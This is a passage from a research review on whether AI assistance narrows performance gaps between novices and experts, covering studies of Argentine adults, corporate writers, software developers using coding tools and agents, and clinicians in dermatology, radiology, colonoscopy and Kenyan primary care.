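Regression to the mean may also explain part of this pattern. The trial cannot rule it out because nobody revised without AI. Midwest Frontier AI reports that the revisions moved students closer to the average but did not change their overall ranking.

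### Less educated adults in Argentina

Even the weakest consultants and law students are highly educated, but the experiment by Cruces and colleagues covers a much wider range of people. In late 2025, they recruited 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45 through survey companies. The more educated group had completed more than half of a qualification beyond high school, and the less educated group had not.

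Participants received an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem. They had to study several sources of information, work out what was wrong and write a reply proposing a solution. The task took about 20 minutes and needed no specialist knowledge. One of the two factors the experiment varied was whether the page included an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

AI narrowed the gap between people with more and less schooling by about three-quarters, from 0.548 to 0.139 standard deviations. This is stronger evidence of skill compression than the consulting result, because Cruces and colleagues grouped people by schooling rather than by a test score, so regression to the mean cannot explain the narrower gap.

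The chat records help explain why some of the gap remained. Both groups got a lot of help from the assistant, but the more educated participants wrote more detailed prompts and organised their work with it better.

Immediately afterwards, everyone had to explain the root cause of the business problem in their own words and recall facts about the case, without using AI. Less educated people who had used AI earlier scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who had not. Among the more educated, the benefit was smaller and could have been due to chance. So relying on AI had not made either group worse at explaining the problem.

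The education gap did reopen, however. Among people who had used AI, the more educated scored 0.200 standard deviations higher on these questions. The follow-up was also an easy test of learning, since it came minutes later and concerned the same problem. It could measure whether people had understood the case but not whether they could solve a new one, and Cruces and colleagues do not treat it as a general test of skill.

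Effort seems to have affected how much people retained. Those who relied heavily on the assistant wrote good replies even when they put in little work, but they did much better on the follow-up only if they had also worked hard at the task. Participants chose how hard to work, though, so the hard workers may have been more capable or interested to begin with.

### Professionals outside their own field

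The Argentine task was designed to require no specialist knowledge. In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could make up for a lack of such knowledge. In 2024, they asked 78 employees of IG Group, a British online trading company, to plan and then write an article for the company's website. Some, chosen at random, had AI tools that the company built for its own use.

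The experts in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) were 12 web analysts, whose job included writing such articles. Another 26 people worked in marketing and knew what the articles were for but did not usually write them. The remaining 40 were software developers and data scientists, who were experienced professionals but novices at this task.

| Average grade (1–5) | Planning without AI | Planning with AI | Writing with AI |
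|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.42 |

With AI, all three groups planned articles about equally well, and all did better than web analysts working without it. The marketing specialists also wrote nearly as well as the web analysts, but the technology specialists' articles scored about 13% lower, and AI barely affected their grades. Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) gives the technology specialists' averages as 3.38 with AI and 3.42 without it. Rand gives 3.42 as the average with AI, so the two accounts differ on which number is which, but the difference is tiny either way.

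Across the groups, AI cut planning time from 63 minutes to 23 and writing time from 87 minutes to 22. Judged on speed alone, programmers using AI would look like productive marketing writers.

Vendraminelli and colleagues attribute the results to how far a person's knowledge is from the task and to the kind of task. A plan follows a template, and an outsider can tell whether a suggested outline is reasonable. Writing the article involves many small judgments about tone and what will appeal to readers. The marketing specialists could make these judgments despite having little practice writing articles.

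*Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) uses interviews with the participants to describe how the technology specialists went wrong. They often edited the AI's drafts like technical documentation. They cut persuasive language because they did not see its value, removed calls to action, and made articles too short to rank well in search engines. One data scientist admitted to adding random material to make the text sound more like marketing.

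Harvard Business Review instead reports that many technology specialists copied and pasted the AI's text. Both may have happened. If the AI's drafts were good, pasting them unchanged should have produced good articles, and the harm came from editing. If the drafts were mediocre, the problem was that the specialists could not improve them. Grading the unedited drafts would help distinguish between these explanations.

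The experiment is also small. If about half of the 12 web analysts had AI, the averages for analysts with and without it each depend on around six people. That is too few to establish that the marketing specialists were as good, since a real difference could easily go undetected. The finding that AI did little for the technology specialists' writing is based on more people, but it comes from one company and one kind of article.

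Lack of knowledge may not have been their only problem. Programmers learn to write technical documents briefly and directly, but that style doesn't suit a marketing article. A complete beginner without that habit might have left more of the AI's draft alone and ended up with a better article.

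## Do junior or senior programmers gain more?

Researchers still disagree about which programmers gain most from AI, even though they can follow far more programmers than consultants or lawyers because programmers' tools log every change they save. In experiments at large companies, junior developers seemed to gain more. One study of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, found gains only among senior developers. Another found the largest percentage gains among the least active developers, although the most active ones added far more code.

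Much of the disagreement probably comes from researchers defining experience differently. The tools also changed so quickly that studies a year or two apart tested quite different kinds of help.

### Three generations of coding tools

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, divide AI coding tools into three generations:

- Autocomplete suggests the next piece of code as the developer types, and the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion. GitHub Copilot, which came out in June 2022, was the first widely used example.
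- Interactive AI agents take a written instruction, read through the project, edit several files, run tests and try again if something fails. The developer watches and approves the changes. These tools, which include Claude Code, spread from early 2025.
- Autonomous AI agents work through a whole task on a remote computer while the developer does something else. The developer reviews the changes afterwards. GitHub and OpenAI both released one in May 2025.

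The line between the two types of AI agent is blurry, since Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way.

A developer using autocomplete judges a few lines at a time, while one using an AI agent has to describe the task well and then check changes spread over many files. Experience could therefore matter more with AI agents, and results for autocomplete may not apply to them.

Researchers have no agreed measure of a programmer's productivity, so they count units of work. A commit is a small set of changes that a developer saves with a short description. A pull request is a larger piece of work submitted for other people to review and add to the project. A release is a version of the software packaged for people to use.

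### The company experiments

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses three randomized experiments with Copilot's autocomplete, which Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran in 2022 and 2023. Across 4,867 developers, those who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests per week, though the margin of error is wide, from about 6% to 46%.

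The evidence on experience comes only from Microsoft. Cui and colleagues split its developers into halves in three ways: by time at the company (the midpoint was between two and four years), by job level, and by number of pull requests before the experiment. The table shows the estimated change in pull requests for each half.

| Microsoft developers | Effect of using Copilot | Effect of being offered Copilot |
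|---|---|---|
| Shorter time at the company | +39% | +15% |
| Longer time at the company | +13% | −5% |
| Junior level | +40% | +13% |
| Senior level | +7% | −8% |
| Fewer earlier pull requests | +33% | +11% |
| More earlier pull requests | +24% | −3% |

The less experienced half gained more from using Copilot in every comparison, but the differences between the halves are small compared with their margins of error, and none is statistically significant. Cui and colleagues call this evidence suggestive in the body of the paper but state the finding more firmly in the abstract.

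The differences in the effect of being offered Copilot are statistically significant, perhaps partly because newer employees were more likely to take up the offer. By the end of the data, 82% of newer developers had tried Copilot, compared with 72% of the rest, and the newer developers were also more likely to keep using it. Similarly, the weakest Alibaba support workers gained more from access largely because they used the AI more often.

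The negative figures for experienced developers are odd, because using Copilot seems to have helped them and it is hard to see why an email offering it would reduce their output by 5 or 8%. The two columns cover different periods, which may explain some of this. The groups' output may also have been changing differently already, since new developers usually produce more as they settle in, while senior ones may move toward planning and management. As in the Alibaba study, the researchers describe no separate adjustment for each group, so these ordinary changes could look like effects of Copilot and exaggerate the advantage for juniors.

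The number of pull requests is also a poor measure of quality. After developers adopted Copilot, reviewers at Microsoft approved a somewhat larger share of the work, but at Accenture a smaller share of software builds succeeded.

### Gains only for senior developers

In *Who Is Using AI to Code?*, Daniotti and three colleagues (2026) found productivity gains from AI for senior developers but none for early-career ones. They studied 160,097 people in six countries who contributed to open-source Python projects between 2019 and 2024. Their productivity estimates come from the 100,097 developers in the United States.

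There was no record of who had used AI, so the researchers trained a program to recognise AI-written code. They collected functions, which are self-contained blocks of code, that people had written in 2018, before capable AI models existed. One AI model described each function in English, and another wrote a new function from the description. The program learned to tell the human and AI versions apart. It attributed to AI about 29% of the Python functions that American developers were writing by the end of 2024.

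The researchers then compared each developer's output in periods of heavier and lighter AI use. Going from no AI-written code to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits on average. The increase was 6.2% for senior developers, while early-career developers showed no statistically significant gain. Seniors also tried more new combinations of libraries (packages of ready-made code), so AI may have helped them move into unfamiliar kinds of software.

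Early-career developers missed out on the gains even though they used AI more than senior developers did. The newest members of GitHub, the website where most of this work takes place, used it for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the longest-standing members. Daniotti and colleagues suggest that seniors are quicker to understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes. The results fit this explanation, but the study measured only how much code people contributed and did not test how well they checked it.

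The study is observational, so AI use may not have caused the extra commits. A developer who starts a new project might both write more code and use more AI. The program that detects AI code also makes mistakes, and the researchers show that these mistakes make the estimated gains too small. The underestimate could be larger for early-career developers if they contribute less code, because a few functions give only a rough estimate of someone's AI use. A real gain for them would then be harder to detect.

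### Larger percentage gains for less active developers

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using Microsoft's usage records and the traces that AI tools leave in public projects. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from exactly one year earlier, and compared how their output changed. The one-year gap reduced the risk that developers in the comparison group were using the same tools undetected.

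Autocomplete had raised commits by 36% and interactive AI agents by 109% between 21 and 30 weeks after adoption. Autonomous AI agents made additional commits equal to 34% of the developer's earlier output. Demirer and colleagues estimated the combined effect at about 180%.

They also divided the sample into four equal groups by how many commits each developer had been making. The table compares the least and most active groups.

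| Tool and group | Commits per week before | Change | Rough number of extra commits per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete, least active | 0.9 | +85% | 0.8 |
| Autocomplete, most active | 24.4 | +21% | 5.1 |
| Interactive AI agents, least active | 0.4 | +217% | 0.9 |
| Interactive AI agents, most active | 20.7 | +62% | 12.8 |
| Autonomous AI agents, least active | 0.3 | +105% | 0.3 |
| Autonomous AI agents, most active | 20.2 | +7% | 1.4 |

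The last column multiplies the starting number by the percentage change. It is only approximate, because the percentages are averages of individual developers' changes.

The least active developers gained more in percentage terms from every generation of tool, but the most active gained more in extra commits. The most active group made about 52 times as many commits as the least active before interactive AI agents and about 26 times as many with them, yet the gap between the groups grew from about 20 commits per week to about 32.

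Averaging percentage gains also gives a lot of weight to developers who do very little. Demirer and colleagues give the example of one developer who goes from 1 commit to 2 and another who goes from 100 to 110. Their average gain is 55%, but together they make only about 11% more commits.

People may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period, which would make the tool look more useful than it is. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Adopting Docker, which packages software so that it runs on different computers, was followed by a lasting rise of 23%. Busy periods therefore can't easily explain an average gain of 109%. They could still distort the figure for the least active group, since one new project can easily triple the output of someone who usually commits once every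 two or three weeks.

### Why the studies disagree

The two GitHub studies define experience differently. Daniotti and colleagues measure it by how long someone has been active on GitHub, while Demirer and colleagues measure it by how much the person has committed recently. Someone who joined in 2012 and now makes two commits a month is senior in the first study and among the least active in the second. Both studies could be right if AI is especially useful to veterans who rarely have time to code.

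Neither measure is the same as skill. A professional may have spent fifteen years writing private company code before opening a GitHub account, and a senior engineer may do almost nothing in public projects. The samples also differ. Demirer and colleagues included only developers who had made commits at least 11 weeks before adopting the tool, which leaves out complete newcomers, while Daniotti and colleagues include people who have only just joined.

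The tools differ too. Daniotti and colleagues' data end in 2024, before interactive AI agents became common, while most of the developers in the other study adopted their tools in 2025. Newer tools may explain part of the difference, since among people who started using Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the gain in commits rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model in November 2025. But they can't explain all of it, because the least active developers also had the largest percentage gain from the autocomplete tools of 2022.

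The studies also measure AI use differently. Demirer and colleagues look at what happens after a person adopts a tool, while Daniotti and colleagues look at how much of the person's code appears to come from AI. A beginner who asks a chatbot to explain an error and then fixes it by hand has benefited from AI, but the detection program would count the fix as human work. If beginners often use AI this way, the Daniotti study would miss some of their gains.

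The setting may explain why juniors did better at Microsoft than in open-source projects. Microsoft's junior developers had passed a selective hiring process, and the colleagues who reviewed their pull requests could catch mistakes in AI-written code that the juniors missed. A personal open-source project may have nobody else to check the code. None of the studies tests this explanation directly, but if it is correct, some of the juniors' gains depended on their colleagues' expertise.

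### From commits to finished software

A rise in commits can greatly exaggerate the increase in useful software. With interactive AI agents, the number of lines developers changed rose by 741%, commits by 109%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. Across all the tools, Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 180% rise in commits led to only 30% more releases.

The 180% includes commits by autonomous AI agents, but the 30% leaves out any releases that those commits contributed to. Without the agents, the figures are about 140% and 30%, which is still a large drop. The 30% also covers fewer developers, because it includes only those who had published a release shortly before adopting the tool.

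Demirer and colleagues think human work slows the later stages. AI can write code quickly, but somebody still has to review it, fit it into the project and decide when it is ready. They found a similar pattern in app stores. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase.

Less active developers had larger percentage gains in commits, but this doesn't show that they finished much more software. If reviewing and releasing code now limit output, experienced developers may have an advantage that commit counts don't measure. Alternatively, the extra commits may include many small projects that nobody meant to release, in which case the drop from commits to releases is weak evidence about skill.

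### Did AI slow experts down?

One of the best-known studies of expert programmers found that AI slowed them down. In early 2025, the AI evaluator METR recruited 16 experienced developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026), a review of research on AI coding tools, points out that the developers nevertheless believed AI had made them faster.

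METR's trial had no novices, so it can't show that experts gained less than novices. It also studied experienced developers only on mature projects, so either their experience or the projects' age could explain the result. *Vibe Coding* (2026), another review, suggests that gains are concentrated among inexperienced developers and in new projects. An expert who knows a project thoroughly can often make a change faster than they can explain it to an AI system. The same expert might gain a lot in an unfamiliar project.

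The result is now mainly of historical interest. In August 2025, METR began a follow-up with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks with AI took 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. Both estimates are consistent with no effect, since the uncertainty ranges run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

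METR considers even these figures unreliable, because the developers who expected most from AI were the least willing to take part. Some refused to do half of their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand. The trial therefore left out many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time.

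Lower pay probably added to the problem, since METR had cut the rate from $150 an hour to $50. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once or worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard to tell how long a task took. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than its 2025 trial suggested, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

### Experts and novices with AI agents

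The largest study of expertise with AI agents is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic makes Claude Code, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating depended on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user. It did not depend on programming experience. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert by telling Claude exactly which accounting rules a program must follow and noticing a case the program got wrong.

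A session counted as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had achieved their goal and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved work that matched the request or the user's confirmation. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for people rated intermediate or above. On a looser measure, 77% of novice sessions were at least partly successful, compared with 91–92% for intermediates and above. These figures compare sessions of similar value on the same kind of work and subject, in the same month and by people in the same broad type of occupation.

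Experts also recovered better when a session ran into trouble, reaching verified success in 15% of these sessions, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up without any code in 19% of them, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. But most of the benefit of expertise came from moving from novice to intermediate.

Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. All ten of the largest occupational groups were within seven percentage points of the software group. Managers did slightly better than software workers, although this may be because they are more likely to tell Claude when they have what they wanted. The results suggest that understanding what the program should do matters more in these sessions than coding skill.

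However, the study measured how often each group succeeded with AI but not without it, so it doesn't show how much each group gained. Suppose novices would have succeeded at 1% of these tasks without AI and experts at 25%. AI would then have added 14 percentage points for novices and at most 8 for experts, even though experts succeeded about twice as often. If both groups would have succeeded at 10% of the tasks without AI, the experts would have gained more.

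The ratings of expertise and success also depend partly on the same evidence. A user who asks Claude to run tests looks more expert, and the tests then provide the evidence for verified success. When a session goes badly, Claude may have to correct the user more often, which makes the user look less expert. This overlap probably exaggerates the difference in verified success. It is less likely to explain why 23% of novice sessions did not reach even partial success, compared with 8–9% for intermediates and above, though Claude judged both expertise and these outcomes from the same transcripts.

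A study of the code editor Cursor by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago has a comparison group, but it measures benefits for whole organisations rather than for individual programmers. According to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, organisations added 39% more finished changes to their projects after an AI agent became Cursor's default way of writing code, and they did not later reverse significantly more changes.

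Developers accepted the AI agent's code at a 6% higher rate for each additional 6.6 years of experience. With autocomplete, less experienced developers had been more willing to accept suggestions. Experienced developers may get better code from AI agents because they give clearer instructions. LeadDev, a trade publication, reports that they were also more likely to ask the AI agent for a plan or an explanation instead of code. But accepting more code doesn't necessarily mean gaining more from it. The top support workers, for example, copied suggestions without getting much faster.

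The evidence doesn't fit neatly with the idea that autocomplete helps juniors most and AI agents help seniors most. Imas describes an internal Google experiment from 2024, before interactive AI agents became common, in which more experienced developers gained more. In Chen and Stratton's study of 500 firms, the estimated gains were slightly larger for senior engineers, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

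The mix of tasks in a job may matter as much as seniority. In a separate analysis of about 17 million task descriptions, Chen and Stratton's *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?* found larger gains on coding tasks that needed little knowledge of the company and smaller gains on security and administrative work. If senior engineers spend more of their time on security and administration, AI could speed up their coding considerably but do little for their overall output.

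Experienced engineers can also be novices at using AI agents. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) tested an AI agent with robotics developers on two separate days and found that their inexperience with such tools was a major reason for the weak results. By the second day, the code they produced with the agent had come closer in quality and readability to code written without AI, but it still did not work as well. Two days are too few to show how far practice would close the gap.

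Feng and Yun (2026) report that experienced developers kept control by giving AI detailed instructions, while novices swung between relying on it too much and cautiously avoiding it. Novices who do this could lose time both by accepting bad code and by turning down useful help.

The wider literature is just as mixed. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review from November, found five studies in which junior developers appeared to benefit more. For senior developers, two studies found smaller gains, one found no significant effect, one found that only experienced developers benefited, and one found a drop in productivity. The review also found that developers who had used AI tools before mostly did better with them, and that gains were smaller on more complex tasks.

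### What do learners retain?

A junior developer who finishes more work with AI may learn less from that work. Shen and Tamkin tested this in 2026 with 52 developers who were learning an unfamiliar Python library. Only some could use an AI assistant, and all of them then took a quiz on the library.

Imas reports that AI did not make the developers faster on average. Those who had AI write nearly all of their code or relied on it to find and fix their errors scored below 40% on the quiz. Developers who asked AI only about concepts, asked for explanations or checked its code against their own understanding scored about as well as those who worked without AI.

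The developers chose how to use the assistant, so the difference in scores may not be due to those choices alone. People who were less interested in the library, or who found it harder, may have been more likely to let AI do the work. Shen and Tamkin also sorted the AI users into six patterns. If about half of the 52 developers had AI, each pattern had only four or five people on average, which is too few to say which way of using AI is best for learning.

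The study does suggest how a junior developer could lose a useful skill. Developers without AI ran into more errors and practiced debugging by fixing them themselves. They would need the same skill to find mistakes in an AI agent's code. But the quiz came soon after the task, so it can't show whether the difference would last through months of work on real projects.

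## Do less experienced clinicians gain more than specialists?

AI image classifiers have often helped less experienced clinicians more than experienced ones. These classifiers take a picture, such as a close-up of a mole or a chest X-ray, and give a probability for each possible diagnosis. Clinicians can also discuss a case in words with a language model such as GPT-4, so its usefulness depends partly on what they tell it. Few trials of language models compare junior and senior doctors, and those that do are too small to show a difference.

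### Skin cancer

The best-known study of image classifiers is *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, by Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues (2020). It tested 302 people from 41 countries. More than half were qualified dermatologists, and most of the rest were trainee dermatologists or general practitioners. They sorted pictures of skin lesions into seven diagnoses, first alone and then with AI.

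Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when the classifier showed a probability for each of the seven diagnoses. It did not improve when the classifier showed only the chance that the lesion was malignant, or similar pictures with known diagnoses.

In Tschandl and colleagues' study, the least experienced clinicians gained the most from AI assistance. The researchers grouped participants by years of experience, so regression to the mean can't explain this. But the correlation between experience and gain was only −0.18, so experience accounted for about 3% of the variation in gain.

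Confidence explains more of the experts' results. Experts gained 13.4 percentage points from AI when they were unsure of their first diagnosis, about the same as the average participant. They were usually right already when they were confident, and gained nothing. The least experienced participants tended to accept a suggestion that contradicted their diagnosis even when they had felt confident. Only 15 participants had more than ten years' experience, so the results for experts are imprecise.

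Later research on skin cancer has mostly found the same pattern. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of 12 studies, found that dermatologists improved least and clinicians from other fields improved most. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* tested a newer classifier, PanDerm, with 41 clinicians. Accuracy rose by 17% among the least competent, 12% in the middle group and 6% among the most competent.

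The clinicians averaged 80% accuracy with PanDerm, close to the 81% it scored alone. As with the law students who used GPT-4, AI may have brought everyone closer to its own level, which helps the weakest most.

Some of AI's benefit to generalists may come from calling more lesions cancer. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, a review of earlier reviews, reports that AI raised the share of cancers caught from 64.6% to 92.5% for generalists, but only from 84.2% to 86.3% for expert dermatologists. Generalists also became 6.3% worse at recognising harmless lesions, while the experts did not get worse. Generalists with AI caught more cancers than experts did, but this doesn't make them better diagnosticians, because clinicians can catch more cancers just by sending more patients for a biopsy.

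### Why radiologists showed no clear pattern

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) did not find that less experienced radiologists gained more from AI. They studied 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, with and without AI. Years of experience, specialist training in chest imaging and earlier use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit.

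Skill did not reliably predict how much radiologists gained from AI either. Yu and colleagues measured each radiologist's unaided accuracy on one set of X-rays and the gain from AI on another, which avoids bias from regression to the mean. When they used the same X-rays for both measurements, weaker radiologists appeared to gain significantly more, but this was a result of that bias.

This result conflicts with the skin cancer studies less than it seems to. Everyone in the X-ray study was a radiologist, while the skin cancer studies compared specialists with general practitioners and trainees. The AI also barely helped the radiologists on average, so neither juniors nor seniors had much to gain. Their estimates were typically off by 6 to 14 points on a 100-point scale, and AI reduced this error by less than 0.1 points.

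The AI's accuracy mattered much more than the radiologist's experience. When the AI's estimate was within 20 points of the correct one, radiologists' errors shrank by 0.7 points on average. In the rare cases where the AI was off by more than 80 points, their errors grew by about 17 points.

The evidence from elsewhere in radiology is limited. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, found several studies in which less experienced readers gained more. However, many of the studies had only one reader in an experience group, so a difference between groups could reflect the individual readers rather than their experience.

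### Colonoscopies on real patients

Most of these studies used test images, but a Norwegian trial compared doctors as they performed colonoscopies. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The seven inexperienced doctors had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the six experienced ones had done more than 1,000. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

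| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors improved significantly with AI. All seven had higher detection rates with it, while three of the experienced doctors had higher rates and three had lower ones. Ordinary learning probably doesn't explain the improvement, because gains from learning should have lasted after the AI was removed. The inexperienced doctors' rate stayed above its starting level in the last phase, but their patients in that phase were older and more often had symptoms. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for such differences, almost none of that increase remained.

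The inexperienced doctors already found polyps more often than the experienced doctors at the start of the trial, so AI did not help them catch up. Two of the six experienced doctors began with detection rates below 15%. Differences between the groups' patients may explain some of this, but long experience doesn't guarantee a high detection rate. The trial had only 13 doctors, so it is weak evidence about inexperienced doctors in general.

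### What happens when the AI is wrong

Experience seems to matter more when AI gives bad advice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggested ratings. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI system, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

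| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most and least experienced radiologists differed in accuracy by only 2.6 percentage points when the AI's suggestions were correct, but by 25.7 points when they were wrong. An accurate tool can therefore make a novice look almost as good as an expert until it makes a mistake. But even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong.

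The size of the drop probably doesn't carry over to hospitals. A tool in clinical use would not be wrong in 12 of 40 cases, and the radiologists knew their ratings could not harm anyone.

Other studies suggest that training offers some protection against being misled by AI. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, those further along in training were much less likely to be misled. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often.

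Experience does not fully protect clinicians from bad AI advice, however. Tschandl and colleagues altered their classifier's output so that it favoured a random wrong diagnosis whenever it had been right. The typical gain of 9.5 percentage points became a loss of 6.3, and every experience group was vulnerable.

AI can also mislead doctors by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes a study of ten British breast-screening readers who examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. They typically found 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed when they worked without it, but only 39% when they worked with it. The readers may have searched less carefully where the software had marked nothing. However, the study was small, and its test set contained unusually many AI errors.

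### Doctors with language models

Access to a language model does not necessarily help doctors, even when the model outperforms them at the task. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, such as Google and medical reference sites. The doctors listed possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and what they would do next.

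Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it had 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers gave the same cases to GPT-4 alone, it scored 92%.

The trial didn't test why the doctors failed to benefit more. They may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. The researchers also refined the instructions they gave to GPT-4, while the doctors had no training in how to use it. Doctors who already used such tools more than once a month gained an estimated 5 points and the rest gained nothing, which may suggest that practice matters, but this difference, too, could easily be due to chance.

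The results by seniority are similarly uncertain. GPT-4 raised scores by an estimated 3 points for residents, who are still in specialist training, and 0.5 points for attending physicians, who have finished it. Each group had about a dozen people, too few for the trial to detect a moderate difference between them.

Later studies haven't settled the question:

- In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial of 92 doctors, those with GPT-4 scored higher on questions about how to treat and manage patients. This is an average for residents and attending physicians together.
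- *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* tested 42 mid-level and senior orthopaedic doctors and found no significant difference in benefit by seniority. It included no junior doctors and was probably too small to detect a difference.
- *The virtual reference radiologist* found the largest gains from an AI assistant among radiologists with little experience, but the overall improvement, from 75.4% to 78.3%, was not statistically significant.

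A 2025 trial in Pakistan tested what happens when a language model gives doctors wrong answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

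Doctors who received only unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received the planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors did not affect scores in the other three cases, they lowered scores by about 28 points in each case that contained one.

Bad advice clearly still misled some doctors after the course. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because it had no untrained doctors for comparison. It also gives no separate results for junior and senior doctors, so it can't show whether experience protects against a language model's mistakes, as it seems to with mammograms. Showing doctors the model's reasoning may not help. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors who received a misleading answer did no better after they saw the reasoning behind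 it.

### Clinics in Kenya

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial on real patients, which enrolled 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree and often make difficult decisions without a senior colleague to ask.

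About half of the officers, chosen at random, had AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o that read their notes during each visit and gave advice automatically. Njeri, an officer quoted in WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, says it helped her catch a baby's heart defect that she would have missed "on any other day".

AI Consult improved the officers' written diagnoses and treatment plans. The odds that expert reviewers judged them appropriate were about 1.7 times as high for each. But it had no clear effect on patients' health. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate favoured AI, but not by enough to rule out chance. Failures were so rare that the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

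An earlier study at the same clinics had looked more promising. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI. Reviewers identified these errors in the records, so the findings are closer to the documentation result than to the result for patients' health.

Officers often didn't fully follow good advice. Reviewers examined 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged 92% mostly or completely safe and appropriate. The officers followed only 20% fully and 57% partly. In 72% of cases, the reviewers thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified. Officers at Penda seem to have erred more by trusting the AI too little than by trusting it too much, which was the danger in the experiments with planted errors.

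Agweyu and colleagues recorded how long ago each officer had qualified and how long they had worked at Penda. They adjusted the overall result for both, but compared subgroups only by patients' age and sex and the time of the visit. The trial therefore shows how AI affected clinicians with less training than doctors, but not whether the newest officers gained more than the veterans.

### Members of the public with chatbots

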